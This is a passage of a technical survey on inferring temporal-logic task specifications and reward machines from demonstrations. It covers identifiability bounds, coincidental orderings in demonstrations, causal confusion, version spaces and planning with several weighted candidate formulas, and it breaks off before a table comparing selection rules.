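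The learner does not need infinitely long histories. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u nodes, histories of up to |S| × u² steps are enough to recover a policy-equivalent machine. The proof goes roughly as follows:

1. Suppose a learned machine fits all histories up to that length, but wrongly puts two longer histories at the same node.
2. Run the true machine and the learned machine side by side. At each step, record the environment's state and the node of each machine. There are at most |S| × u² combinations.
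3. A longer history must repeat a combination. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences gives a shorter history that ends in the same combination.
4. Shortening both histories in this way produces the same mistake within the length limit, which contradicts step 1.

In practice, histories much shorter than the bound can be enough. In one test, an agent patrolled four rooms in order on a 4 × 4 grid. The bound for four nodes is 256 steps, but histories of six steps left only six solutions, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. When Shehab and colleagues put a hallway between the rooms, they needed longer histories because the agent had to pass through it each time, and they recovered the machine from nine steps.

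In their last test, a robot has to stack blocks in arrangement a and then in arrangement b, without passing through a forbidden arrangement d. If it succeeds, it receives a reward of 1 at every later step. If it passes through d, it receives 0.2 once and then nothing. In both cases its later actions don't affect its reward, so it acts at random. A learner that watches only the actions cannot tell whether the robot has succeeded or failed, so policy-equivalence can miss this difference.

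More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the data, but only one with up to three nodes did, not counting renamed copies. This machine explains the robot's behaviour with one node fewer than the true machine, presumably because it doesn't need separate nodes for success and failure, but it would be a poor basis for a monitor.

A similar bound holds for formulas, because every LTLf formula has a DFA that accepts the same traces. If two formulas have DFAs with m and n states and disagree on any reachable trace, they disagree on a reachable trace of at most |S| × m × n steps. One can therefore check environment-equivalence without examining arbitrarily long runs, though the bound can be large because a formula's DFA can be far larger than the formula.

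The recovery guarantee does not apply to successful demonstrations. Shehab and colleagues assume that the learner sees what the demonstrator would do after every possible history, including those that contain mistakes. A set of successes omits the failed runs, and a finite set gives only rough estimates of the action probabilities. Shehab and colleagues do not establish how many demonstrations would be enough and leave that question to future work.

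*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the learner knows which proposition holds in each state. The learner must infer both the propositions and the reward machine, and histories up to the same length limit are still enough. The guarantee again holds only up to policy-equivalence, so the learned propositions may differ from the ones a person would have chosen.

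### Which results about rewards apply to formulas

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, offer a general way to decide whether ambiguity matters. Let f(R) be the data that a reward function R would produce, given unlimited observation, and let g(R) be what the user wants to compute from it. The ambiguity is harmless if

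f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

The same test works for formulas. F door and the intended formula produce the same data in the locked building and classify every run there the same way. The ambiguity therefore matters only if the user needs more than that classification, such as a route through an unlocked building.

Two of their results have close counterparts for formulas. The reward for an unreachable transition can have any value, even if the learner sees the exact total reward of every run that can occur. This corresponds to environment-equivalence. If the learner sees only optimal behaviour, the rewards in reachable states that the demonstrator never visits can also vary widely, as long as they don't make those states attractive to visit. This corresponds to formulas that disagree only about runs too inefficient to demonstrate.

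Another result has much worse consequences for rewards than for formulas. Suppose that pushing a door opens it half the time. The true reward is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it stays shut, so a push is worth 0.5 on average. A reward of −1 if the door opens and 2 if it stays shut has the same average and leads to the same behaviour. In a building where pushing works 90% of the time, a push is worth 0.9 on average under the true reward but −0.7 under the other.

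Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the learner's data depend only on such averages, the learned reward can imply any average wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones. The result requires a reward that depends on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

A formula is true or false of each run, regardless of how likely the run is. F door is true of any run in which the door opens, whether pushing works half the time or nearly always. Environment-equivalent formulas therefore remain equivalent when the probabilities change, as long as the same traces remain possible. But changing the probabilities can distinguish formulas that were indistinguishable only because they had the same optimal run.

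Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of ambiguity. Representational ambiguity arises because multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them never changes what an agent should do, much as rewriting a formula in an equivalent form doesn't change which traces it accepts. Experimental ambiguity arises when the behaviour observed in one environment fits two rewards that would lead to different behaviour in another. For example, an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x may value only x, or it may also value a square y that lies on the way. Moving the walls can reveal which.

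If an experimenter can build any environment, a small number of environments is provably enough to identify the reward, apart from its scale and any added constant. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs of states, with many pairs in the same environment. The agent then chooses between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, which gives the value of that state. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 environments.

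A run either satisfies a formula or violates it, so there are no intermediate values to search for, but an experimenter could use a similar forced choice. Suppose an environment allows only two runs, and the experimenter knows that the hard one satisfies the task but not whether the easy one does. A demonstrator who minimises effort will choose the easy run if it satisfies the task and the hard one otherwise. The experimenter can therefore tell from the choice whether the easy run satisfies the task, even though the demonstrator only produces successes.

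*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* reports that just two environments are typically enough to identify a reward, if they differ in a suitable way. A change to the reward that has no effect on behaviour in one environment then usually affects behaviour in the other, because the numbers would have to match exactly in both. There is no reason to expect the same of formulas. If a hundred buildings with different layouts all have locked doors, none of them would distinguish F door from the intended formula.

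Letting the learner and demonstrator interact does not remove the ambiguity by itself. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) discusses a method in which a person and an agent act together so the agent can learn what the person wants. It notes that the reward is still unidentifiable because there is only one environment.

### What a set of environments must contain

Suppose φ is the task and ψ is a rival formula. What the environments must provide depends on the data:

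- If someone labels runs, at least one environment must have a reachable trace on which φ and ψ disagree, and that trace must be among the labelled ones.
- If the learner has only successes and assumes nothing about effort, some demonstration must violate ψ. No environment can provide one if ψ is weaker than φ.
- If demonstrators save effort, it is also enough to have an environment and a starting point where ψ has a much cheaper run than φ.

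To make the last condition precise, let c(φ) be the lowest cost of satisfying φ from that starting point, and let δ be the allowance for wasted effort. The learner can reject ψ if

c(ψ) < c(φ)/(1 + δ).

With δ = 0.2, the unlocked corridor rules out F key ∧ F door from the west, because 3 is less than 5/1.2 (about 4.2), but not from the east, because 3 is more than 3/1.2 (2.5).

The unlocked corridor can also rule out the intended formula if the task is only F door. An efficient demonstrator who enters from the west then opens the door after 1 metre without taking the key, and this success violates the intended formula. If the demonstrator fetches the key out of habit, the demonstration satisfies both formulas and cannot distinguish them.

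When many rival rewards remain and an experimenter can choose only from a fixed set of environments, Amin and Singh suggest choosing, at each step, the environment that is guaranteed to rule out the most rewards, whatever the agent does there. They prove that this greedy method needs only a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible strategy to rule out nearly as much. In their simulations with 10 × 10 mazes, each maze they tried left an error of more than 5 in the estimated reward of at least one square when used alone, where the largest true reward was 10.

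The greedy method should also be useful for formulas, since each new demonstration can only remove candidates. But it cannot distinguish formulas that are equivalent in every environment on the list. If all the available buildings have locked doors, the experimenter has to find another building or ask someone about the order.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

If an agent will only work in the locked building, it does not matter which of the four formulas it learns. All four allow the same runs there, so a planner, monitor or reward signal based on any of them would work equally well.

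Formulas that tie only on effort are less interchangeable. An agent that always enters the unlocked corridor from the east can safely plan with F key ∧ F door, because its shortest route takes the key first anyway. A monitor cannot safely use that formula, because another agent may open the door first and go back for the key. The agent would also plan incorrectly if someone blocked the eastern entrance.

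Environment-equivalent formulas stay equivalent when joined to others with "and", "or" or "not", but may not when placed inside a temporal operator, even if the building never changes. For example, the locked building allows the run (key, door, –). The formula X F door accepts this run because the door opens at the second step, but X((¬door U key) ∧ F door) rejects it because X evaluates the formula inside it from the second step on, after the key has been taken.

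The most obvious danger is a change of environment. Chou and colleagues recommend temporal logic partly because a formula can remain valid in environments where a learned reward would not. This is true of the correct formula, but demonstrations in a locked building do not show which formula is correct. If the task requires the key, an agent that has learned F door may fail in an unlocked building by opening the door without it. If the task was only to open the door, an agent that has learned a formula that also requires the key walks 4 metres further than necessary, and if the new building has no key, it leaves an unlocked door closed.

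## How do coincidences in demonstrations enter the formula?

A learned formula can be too strict, requiring something that merely happened during the demonstrations. This is the opposite error from learning a trivial formula. For example, an agent might leave an unlocked door closed because there is no key to take.

Suppose a learner watches several people set a table. Everyone puts down the fork before the knife, so ¬knife U fork fits every run, although either order is fine (coincidental order). The light is on throughout every run, so G light fits too, although the task has nothing to do with the light (coincidental company). Opening the cutlery drawer switches on a lamp inside it, so "drawer" and "lamp" always become true together (common cause), and the learner can't tell whether the task requires F drawer or F lamp.

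More demonstrations eliminate the rule about the fork as soon as someone puts the knife down first. They eliminate G light only if someone sets the table with the light off, which may never happen if every recording takes place in the same laboratory. No number of demonstrations in that kitchen can distinguish F drawer from F lamp, because the two formulas are environment-equivalent there.

### How many runs it takes to break a coincidental order

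Suppose a task consists of ten events that can happen in any order, and the demonstrator picks an order at random each time. Ten events form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The first run puts every pair in some order, and each later run repeats that order with probability 1/2. A pair therefore keeps the same order in all N runs with probability 1/2ᴺ⁻¹, and the expected number of pairs that do so is

45/2ᴺ⁻¹ = 90/2ᴺ.

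Five runs leave about 2.8 coincidental orders on average, and it takes fourteen runs to bring the expected number below 0.01. Having more events requires only a few more runs. A hundred events form 4,950 pairs, but twenty random runs are enough to get below 0.01.

The demonstrator's habits matter much more. Suppose the demonstrator follows a usual order in 80% of runs and picks a random order in the rest. Each pair then appears in its usual order 90% of the time, and the expected number of surviving pairs is 45 × (0.9ᴺ + 0.1ᴺ).

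| Runs | Surviving pairs, random order | Surviving pairs, with the habit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.5 | 36.9 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 26.6 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 15.7 |
| 14 | 0.005 | 10.3 |

With this habit, it takes 80 runs to get below 0.01. If the demonstrator never departs from the usual order, all 45 pairs remain no matter how many runs there are. Recruiting more people helps only if their habits differ. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* (2019) gives the example of a teacher who always places the dishes before the cutlery, which could be a coincidence or a social convention.

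### Why tightness makes it worse

A coincidental order fits every demonstration, and adding it to a formula usually makes the formula stronger. A learner that searches for the tightest formula will therefore add as many coincidences as its size limit allows. If the formula already contains the fork and the knife, joining it to ¬knife U fork adds at most three distinct subformulas: ¬knife, the "until" and the "and". A limit nine above the size of the right formula has room for three such rules, which is about the number of coincidental orders that remain after five random runs.

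Lowering the limit doesn't solve the problem, because a learner with room for only one rule about order may keep a coincidental one and drop a real one.

### Extra orders in simulation and at the dinner table

Shah and colleagues tested their Bayesian learner on tasks with known rules, using only successful runs. They measured agreement by dividing the number of clauses that the learned and true formulas share by the number that appear in either. They report more than 90% agreement in simulation and on a real table-setting task.

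In one simulation, an agent had to visit five places in any order. Shah and colleagues report in the later journal version that, with either of two priors over orderings, the true formula was the most probable one after ten or more runs. This fits the arithmetic above, since five places form ten pairs, and the expected number of pairs that occur in the same order in all ten random runs is 20/2¹⁰ ≈ 0.02.

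In another simulation, the agent had to visit places 1, 3 and 5 in that order, and places 2 and 4 at any time. After ten or more runs, the true formula was among the five most probable. The required order makes coincidences more likely. Place 2 can come before, between or after places 1, 3 and 5, which gives four positions, and it comes after place 1 in three of them. If the agent chooses evenly among the permitted orders, four of the seven pairs with no required order fall the same way 75% of the time. An expected 0.23 pairs then keep the same order by chance in all ten runs, about twelve times as many as when the agent can visit all five places in any order.

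In the dinner-table task, six people gave 71 demonstrations with up to eight pieces. They had to keep their wrists away from a centrepiece, place every piece that the meal required, and put down the large plate, the small plate and the bowl in that order. One prior built the ordering rules from separate chains. The original paper states that with this prior the learner identified the true formula in all cases, but the journal version claims only that the formula was among the five most probable.

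With the other prior, which favours longer chains of subtasks, the most probable formula after all 71 runs still had one extra rule, that the fork goes down before the spoon. All but four of the runs satisfied this rule. If every run used both pieces, random placement would produce a split this uneven less than once in a trillion attempts, so the order was presumably a habit or a convention. The true formula has 12 clauses, so a formula with one extra clause scores 12/13, or 92%, which means that a formula can score above 90% and still contain a wrong rule.

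Under the scoring Shah and colleagues describe, the four exceptions should have been enough to reject the fork rule. Each run that satisfies a formula doubles the formula's score once per clause, and each violating run is supposed to cancel four satisfying ones. If the true formula, with 12 clauses, fits all 71 runs, it gets 71 × 12 = 852 doublings. With the fork rule, the formula has 13 clauses and fits 67 runs but fails on four, so it gains 67 × 13 = 871 doublings and loses 4 × 4 × 13 = 208, leaving 663. The learner may have missed the better formula because it drew 10,000 samples instead of trying every formula. Or the program may have used a weaker penalty than the one described, since the printed equation, taken literally, gives a much weaker one.

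Shah and colleagues say that extra orders "do not induce incorrect behaviors". This is true of an agent that satisfies the learned formula. But if the formula wrongly requires the fork to be placed before the spoon, a monitor would reject a correctly set table when the spoon was placed first, and an agent whose fork was still in the dishwasher would wait for it before placing the spoon.

### What support and confidence miss

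Specification miners usually filter out coincidences by requiring a minimum support (how often the data confirm a rule) and a minimum confidence (how often the rule holds when it applies). The fork rule held in 67 of 71 runs, or 94%, so it would pass a 90% threshold. A 100% threshold would reject it, but could also reject a real rule because of one faulty recording.

Even a confidence threshold of 100% lets many coincidences through. *Mining Message Flows from System-on-Chip Execution Traces* (2020) describes a miner that accepts a pair of messages only if each always occurs with the other. It still extracts invalid patterns from accidental correlations, and the paper recommends using more traces with diverse orderings.

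Le and Lo (2015), in *Beyond Support and Confidence*, point out that false rules often have the same support and confidence as correct ones. They cite a report that up to 65% of mined rules were false. To look for better measures, they recorded 14 Java programs and ranked candidate rules about pairs of method calls by 38 measures. They judged the rankings against 683 known rules. Seven measures did better than confidence and eleven better than support, but only the odds ratio, which also depends on how often neither event occurs, was significantly better than both.

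Measures of association can detect some coincidental company. One of them, lift, is

P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B)).

Suppose the door opens in 10 of 100 recorded steps and the light is on in all 100. The rule "whenever the door opens, the light is on" has a confidence of 100%, but its lift is 0.1/(0.1 × 1) = 1, which means no association. If opening the door switches on a lamp that is otherwise off, the rule for the lamp has a lift of 0.1/(0.1 × 0.1) = 10. Ranking rules by lift therefore places the lamp, which shares a cause with the door, above the light that is always on.

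Combining data badly can also create coincidences. Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (*Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, 2026) mined rules from network traffic at 21 receivers whose clocks all started at zero. One rule explained 11.6% of its target events when they evaluated each receiver separately. When they put all the traces on one time axis, the figure rose to 91.6%, because an event on one continent could count as the explanation for an event on another.

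They also shuffled the packets while keeping the timestamps fixed, to see how much the rules' scores depended on order. One rule explained over 99% of its targets, and shuffling changed this by only about 0.3 percentage points. They caution that order may still matter for that rule, since a score so close to 100% has little room to rise. A similar shuffle could help a learner detect an order that arises only because an event is very frequent, but the learner couldn't use it to distinguish a habit from a requirement, because shuffling disrupts both.

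Thresholds for single rules are also a poor guide to how well the whole formula fits. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (Cecconi, Barbaro and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one rule that applies 100 times and never fails, and another that applies twice and fails once. Their average confidence is 75%, although only one application in 102 failed. When a miner joins its rules with "and", the single-rule scores can instead overstate the fit. If twenty rules each hold in 95% of runs and their exceptions fall in different runs, no run satisfies all twenty.

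### When more information makes a learner worse

Neural networks trained to copy a demonstrator's actions can have a related problem. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example, in which a network learns to drive from images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can predict braking from the light, since a driver who has just started to brake usually continues. When the network drives, it fails to brake until the light is on, but the light comes on only when it brakes. A network trained on the same images without the dashboard learns to brake based on the road and drives well.

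De Haan and colleagues tested this in two control tasks and three video games by adding the demonstrator's previous action to the network's input. Networks given this extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In the game Pong, the network with the extra input predicted the actions in held-out demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played. They also reproduce results from a driving simulator, in which a network given the car's past positions averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4 for one without them.

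*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) notes that de Haan and colleagues had themselves added the misleading variable to simplified environments. It studies the more natural case where the network can infer the previous action from recent observations.

Extra propositions can hurt a formula learner too. If ten irrelevant events also occur in random order during the table setting, the number of pairs rises from 45 to 190, and the expected number of coincidental orders after five runs rises from 2.8 to 11.9. New demonstrations will expose many of these coincidences. But if the coincidence is a light that is always on or a lamp wired to the drawer, held-out demonstrations also contain it, so the learner's formula passes the test, much as the networks did.

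Work on this problem in robot learning is fairly recent. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands next to a bowl during training, and the robot learns to find the cup by looking for the bowl. *CUPID* (2025) describes a physical test where a robot had to pull a book from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lay on top of it. In the demonstrations, each motion occurred more often with a certain background colour. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), which reports the same test, the robot succeeded 44% of the time and often pulled horizontally because the background was white. Identifying the demonstrations responsible for the failures and rebalancing the data raised the success rate to 84%.

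Each motion often appeared with a particular background colour, but the data contained exceptions. A learner that requires its formula to fit every demonstration would have dropped the colour rule at the first exception. Neural networks can keep such a rule through many more exceptions. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents by reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, and found that a cue in the prompt led them to search needlessly during mathematics tasks. The effect was clear when at least 80% of the training examples matched the cue, and it largely disappeared at 70% and below.

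### Comparing the remedies

The table shows which coincidences each remedy can remove.

| Remedy | Coincidental order | Coincidental company | Common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More runs of the same kind | if the order varies | if the surroundings vary | no |
| Deliberately varied runs | yes | yes | only in another environment |
| Intervention | yes | yes | if someone can break the link |
| Leaving out a proposition | only if the event is irrelevant | yes | yes |

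Varying the order deliberately takes far fewer demonstrations than waiting for it to vary by chance. At the dinner table, two runs could rule out every coincidental order. In the first, the demonstrator places the large plate, small plate and bowl, then the fork, knife, spoon, glass and mug. In the second, the demonstrator places the last five in reverse order, then the large plate, small plate and bowl. Every pair of objects whose order is free then appears in both orders. However, planning these runs requires knowing which orders are free, and a demonstrator who knows that could also tell the learner directly.

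Intervening means changing one thing to see whether it matters. Someone could switch off the light and ask the demonstrator to set the table again. If the demonstrator carries on in the dark, the run refutes G light. If they switch the light back on, the light might be part of the task, or they might just need it to see. To tell the drawer's role from its lamp's, someone would have to disconnect the lamp and ask whether opening the drawer still counts.

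De Haan and colleagues intervened by training a network that could act on any subset of the variables it observed, then trying out different subsets. They chose among the subsets either by the total reward from each run or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. In the two control tasks, tens of runs were enough to identify the right variables. In the video games, asking the expert was ineffective, but trying out the subsets still helped. The method also did worse when each variable mixed relevant and irrelevant information. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids both expert questions and rewards by changing the starting state and hiding the observations that cause confusion. In two simulated tasks, it performed almost as well as a learner for which people had removed those observations by hand.

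Restricting the vocabulary takes the least work during the demonstrations. If "light" is not a proposition, no formula can require the light. Some methods for neural networks similarly limit the influence of irrelevant parts of images. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) masks the less relevant regions, and *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look to guide the network's attention. Restricting the vocabulary would also have removed the distractor propositions in Chou and colleagues' robot-arm experiment. It can't remove the rule about the fork and the spoon, because the task needs both pieces. And if the light matters, as it does when someone develops photographs, a learner without that proposition cannot learn the rule from any number of demonstrations.

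## Should a learner keep all consistent formulas or commit to one?

Even with varied demonstrations and a well-chosen vocabulary, more than one formula usually fits. The learner can return one of them or keep them all.

A learner's version space is the set of all formulas in its hypothesis class that are consistent with the data. In *Version Spaces*, Mitchell (1977) described a method that finds every rule consistent with a set of positive and negative examples, and discussed its use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules in chemical spectroscopy. The course notes *Version Space Search*, which cite his 1982 account, summarise the method as generalising after a positive example and specialising after a negative one.

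The learner doesn't have to list every consistent formula, because two boundaries can describe the whole set. In slides for his textbook, Mitchell defines the general boundary as the set's most general members and the specific boundary as its most specific members. For formulas, the most general members are the weakest and the most specific are the strongest, and every other member lies between them.

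For the seven key-and-door formulas, the general boundary is `true` and the specific boundary is the intended formula. If the demonstrator then shows (door, key, door) as a success, this rules out the intended formula and ¬door U key, so the specific boundary moves to F(key ∧ F door). A further success, (door, –, –), moves it to F door. The general boundary stays at `true` because `true` fits any set of successes.

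Only failures can move the general boundary inwards. If the learner has just the two original demonstrations and someone labels (key, –, –) a failure, the boundary moves from `true` to `F door`. Labelling (door, key, door) a failure then moves it to the intended formula, where the two boundaries meet.

Leaving `true` out of the class changes little. The general boundary would then contain F key and F door, and the success (door, –, –) would remove F key. No stronger formula would replace it, because a success that rules out a formula also rules out every stronger one.

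### Letting the formulas vote

A learner that keeps all seven formulas can judge a new run by counting how many of them accept it.

| Formulas that accept the trace | Number of such traces | What happens in them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6 | the door opens, but not before the key is taken | (key, door, door) |
| 5 | 1 | the door opens before the key is taken and again afterwards | (door, key, door) |
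| 4 | 5 | the door opens only before the key is taken | (door, key, –) |
| 3 | 7 | the agent takes the key but never opens the door | (key, –, –) |
| 2 | 7 | the agent opens the door but never takes the key | (door, –, –) |
| 1 | 1 | neither happens | (–, –, –) |

If the intended formula is one of the seven, any trace that all seven accept must be a success. A learner that keeps all seven can therefore classify the undemonstrated run (key, door, door) as a success with certainty, and can mark (door, key, door) as undecided because the formulas classify it differently. A learner that commits to F door accepts both runs, as well as (door, –, –), without indicating that the evidence for them differs. A learner that commits to the intended formula classifies all three correctly, but cannot identify which classifications depended on the choice of formula.

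The learner can never be certain that a sequence is a failure here, because the formula `true` accepts every sequence. A majority vote is also unreliable, since five of the seven formulas accept (door, key, door), which is a failure.

The vote is informative only because the class contains so few formulas. If the vote included all 2²⁵ sets of traces consistent with the demonstrations, it would be unanimous on the two demonstrated traces and evenly split on every other trace.

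The consistent formulas in a restricted class can also all agree on a wrong answer. Those of size up to two all accept the trace (–, door, key), where the door opens before anyone takes the key. The intended formula rejects this trace, but it has size six and so is outside the class.

### Keeping the set without listing it

The learner can tell whether every candidate accepts a trace by checking only the formulas on the specific boundary, because every other candidate is weaker than at least one of them. This is easiest when the class is closed under intersection, meaning that joining any two of its formulas with "and" gives a formula equivalent to one in the class. A finite class of this kind has a single strongest consistent formula, which is why the tightest automaton with a limited chain length is unique.

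A class is also closed under intersection if it consists of every conjunction of clauses from a given list. If 15 of the clauses hold in every demonstration, they can be combined in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 ways, but the learner only needs to store the 15 clauses. If the right formula is in the class, any run that satisfies all 15 will succeed.

In other classes, the specific boundary can have many members. The learner can then keep the demonstrations and, whenever it needs a verdict on a new run, search for a formula that fits them but rejects the run. For example, it can label (key, door, door) a failure and run a search like Neider and Gavran's with a size limit of three. The search finds X ¬door, which fits both demonstrations and rejects the new run, so the verdict is open. If the search had found nothing, the run would be a certain success. But each verdict requires a new search, which can be slow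 when the size limit is large.

Chou and colleagues apply the same idea to regions of space. Suppose a robot on a track has to stop in a docking zone, and the zones that fit its demonstrations run from 2 to 5 metres, 3 to 6 metres and 2 to 6 metres. Points between 3 and 5 metres are guaranteed to be inside the zone, points below 2 or above 6 metres are guaranteed to be outside, and the rest are undecided. To test whether a point is guaranteed to be inside, the method adds the constraint that the point lies outside the region. If the solver then finds no region that explains the demonstrations, the point must be inside. A related calculation finds the largest box around a point for which the same guarantee holds.

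These estimates are provably conservative. Every guaranteed-inside point is inside the true region and every guaranteed-outside point is outside it, because the true region is itself one of the candidates. The theorem assumes that the learner already knows the structure of the formula and the cost function.

In the quadrotor test, the guaranteed regions grew with each demonstration and matched the true ones after four. However, Chou and colleagues' learner kept every consistent region but committed to one formula, and they calculated the guaranteed regions using that formula's structure. After one demonstration, the structure was wrong because it treated the building as a place to visit, so the theorem gave no guarantee at that stage.

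A third approach is to keep a weighted sample of formulas. Shah and colleagues store a probability for each distinct formula their sampler visits, and note that these probabilities give a measure of confidence in the verdict on a new run. They based the weights on a version of the size principle. In one simulated task, the number of distinct formulas in the sample fell as demonstrations were added. The number did not fall when they gave the same likelihood to every formula that fit the demonstrations, because another successful demonstration then changes the weights only if it contradicts a formula.

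### Searching for probable tasks

When the class is large, even finding good candidates to keep is difficult. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, developed a method that looks for them by guessing which runs would succeed or fail. Their method, DISS, gives each task φ an energy,

U(φ) = size(φ) + θ × surprise(φ),

and a probability proportional to e^(−U(φ)). The surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that someone doing the task would produce the demonstrations, and θ sets how much it counts compared with size. A task is therefore probable if it is simple and makes the demonstrations unsurprising.

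To calculate the surprise, the method uses a model of the demonstrator that Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) had applied to task specifications in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. The modelled agent favours actions likely to lead to success, but it doesn't always choose the best one and can't foresee chance events. They explain that an earlier maximum-entropy model let the agent's choices depend on future events, so it would underrate the risk of slipping.

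The newer model can also infer the intended task from a failed attempt. In one example, wind pushes an agent off course and it never reaches the yellow tile, but its actions still suggest that it was trying to. A strict version space would exclude the correct task because the run violates it, while a weighted set can keep it.

DISS represents tasks as DFAs and repeats these steps:

1. Use a SAT solver to list the 20 smallest DFAs that agree with the labelled runs so far, and pick one at random, favouring smaller ones. At the start there are no labelled runs.
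2. Calculate how an agent with that task would behave, and choose a point at which to depart from the demonstration, guided by where a change would do most to reduce the surprise.
3. Generate a run that departs there and whose label, if reversed, should make the demonstration less surprising.
4. Add the run to the labelled runs with its label reversed.

If the demonstrator ignored an easy run that the DFA accepts, the method guesses that the run is a failure. It can also guess that a run the DFA rejects is a success if this would make the demonstrator's choice look less risky. The method has to be able to abandon these guesses, so it uses simulated annealing, a search that sometimes accepts a worse candidate. Every ten rounds, it returns to one of the best earlier points.

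Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on the rule about drying off, again on a grid with lava and water. In one demonstration, the agent slips into the water and goes to a drying tile before the recharging tile. If the task were only to recharge and avoid lava, this detour would be surprising. The method therefore marks the direct route to the recharging tile as a failure, which steers the search towards DFAs with a rule about drying off.

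In the first test, the method received two complete demonstrations and no other information about the task. In the second, it received one incomplete demonstration, along with the information that the agent had to recharge and avoid lava. The table compares the method's running time with that of two alternatives, one that tries DFAs in order of size and one that picks the point of departure at random.

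| Method | Two demonstrations | One incomplete demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 s | 353 s |
| Random point of departure | 764 s | 464 s |
| In order of size | 617 s | 820 s |

The method also found DFAs with higher probability than either alternative did, and in fewer rounds. In the second test, it found a probable DFA in fewer than six rounds. It also found a larger number of highly probable DFAs, which is useful for a learner that keeps several. These results come from one grid and one task, so they show that the search can work but not how often it will.

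In both tests, the best DFA included the drying rule. It differed from the true task in what it accepted after the agent reached a certain kind of tile, where runs effectively ended within the 15 steps the planner considered. Many of the resulting sequences had exactly the same energy, so a learner that returned only one DFA could be making an arbitrary choice. Keeping the sample avoids that choice, but the search can miss candidates, so agreement within the sample is weaker evidence than agreement across the whole version space.

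### What is lost by committing

Committing to one formula lets people read and correct it, which is impractical with 32,768 formulas. Most planners and verification tools also take one formula as input. For a rich hypothesis class, the version space may be far too large to list.

The main argument for keeping all consistent formulas is that the learner can detect where it might be wrong. A monitor with all seven key-and-door formulas can refer the run (door, key, door) to a person because the formulas disagree about it, while a monitor with only F door accepts it. Keeping the set also makes later evidence easier to use. If someone labels that run a failure, the first monitor still has two candidates, but the second has none. The second could search again if it had saved the demonstrations, but it would have had no basis for referring the run to a person before someone supplied the label.

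*Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* weakens the argument about planners by showing how to plan with several weighted formulas at once, provided that each combines requirements that a finite run can confirm with requirements that a finite run can refute. After each step, the method works out what each formula still requires and adds the combination of these remaining requirements to the agent's state. It rewards the agent according to which formulas the run satisfies. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the problem. The number of combinations could grow quickly, but many never occur. In the paper's example with two formulas, only five of the 12 possible combinations occur.

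### Acting on several formulas at once

An agent can sometimes satisfy every candidate formula. In the same example, one formula (probability 0.7) requires the agent to visit a place, and the other (probability 0.3) also requires it to visit a different place first. Visiting both in that order satisfies both formulas, so the agent should follow the order even though it is probably not required. In a similar example from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020), a robot setting a table satisfies both candidate formulas by placing the plate, then the bowl, and leaving out the fork.

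The agent only has to follow the strongest of the seven key-and-door formulas, because every run that satisfies it also satisfies the other six. An agent can therefore commit to one formula for its own behaviour and still keep the set for judging other agents.

In other cases, no run satisfies every candidate. For example, if an alarm sounds at the first step of a new run, the agent cannot obey both G(alarm → X key) and G(alarm → X ¬key), which fit the original demonstrations equally well. *Planning With Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* points out that there is no single definition of satisfying a set of weighted formulas, and it offers four.

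Suppose the learner has three candidate rules for the step after an alarm: take the key (probability 0.45), do not take the key (0.30), and open the door (0.25). Opening the door satisfies the last two rules. The table shows what the agent would do under each definition.

| Criterion | What the agent tries to satisfy | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | the most probable formula | take the key |
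| Maximum coverage | as many formulas as possible | open the door |
| Minimum regret | formulas with the highest total probability | open the door (0.55 against 0.45) |
| Chance constrained, with a 0.3 risk of failure | the same, but using only the most probable formulas that together reach 0.7 | take the key (0.45 against 0.30) |

If the first rule's probability rose above 0.5, minimum regret would also favour taking the key, while maximum coverage would still favour opening the door. The paper recommends minimum regret for formulas inferred from demonstrations, and maximum coverage when the formulas come from different experts. The other two criteria can save computing time when a few formulas have most of the probability.

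None of the four accounts for how bad each mistake would be. If opening the door during an alarm could let a fire spread, a probability of 0.55 might not be enough to justify opening it. The formulas cannot express this because they treat all failures alike.

Satisfying only the weakest candidate avoids conflicts, but it may not accomplish the task. If the weakest candidate is `true`, the agent can satisfy it by doing nothing.

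The strongest candidate, however, may be impossible to satisfy in a new building. If there is no key, the agent can't satisfy five of the seven formulas. Opening the door satisfies the other two, and doing nothing satisfies only `true`, so an agent using either maximum coverage or minimum regret would open the door. A learner that kept the set can at least detect that most of its candidates are now impossible and ask someone before it acts.

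### Smallest, tightest or most probable?

A learner that must return one formula needs a rule for choosing it. To compare three rules, suppose that the seven formulas are the whole hypothesis class, each additional subformula halves a formula's prior probability, and the likelihood follows the size principle. The table shows the resulting probabilities after two and five valid demonstrations.

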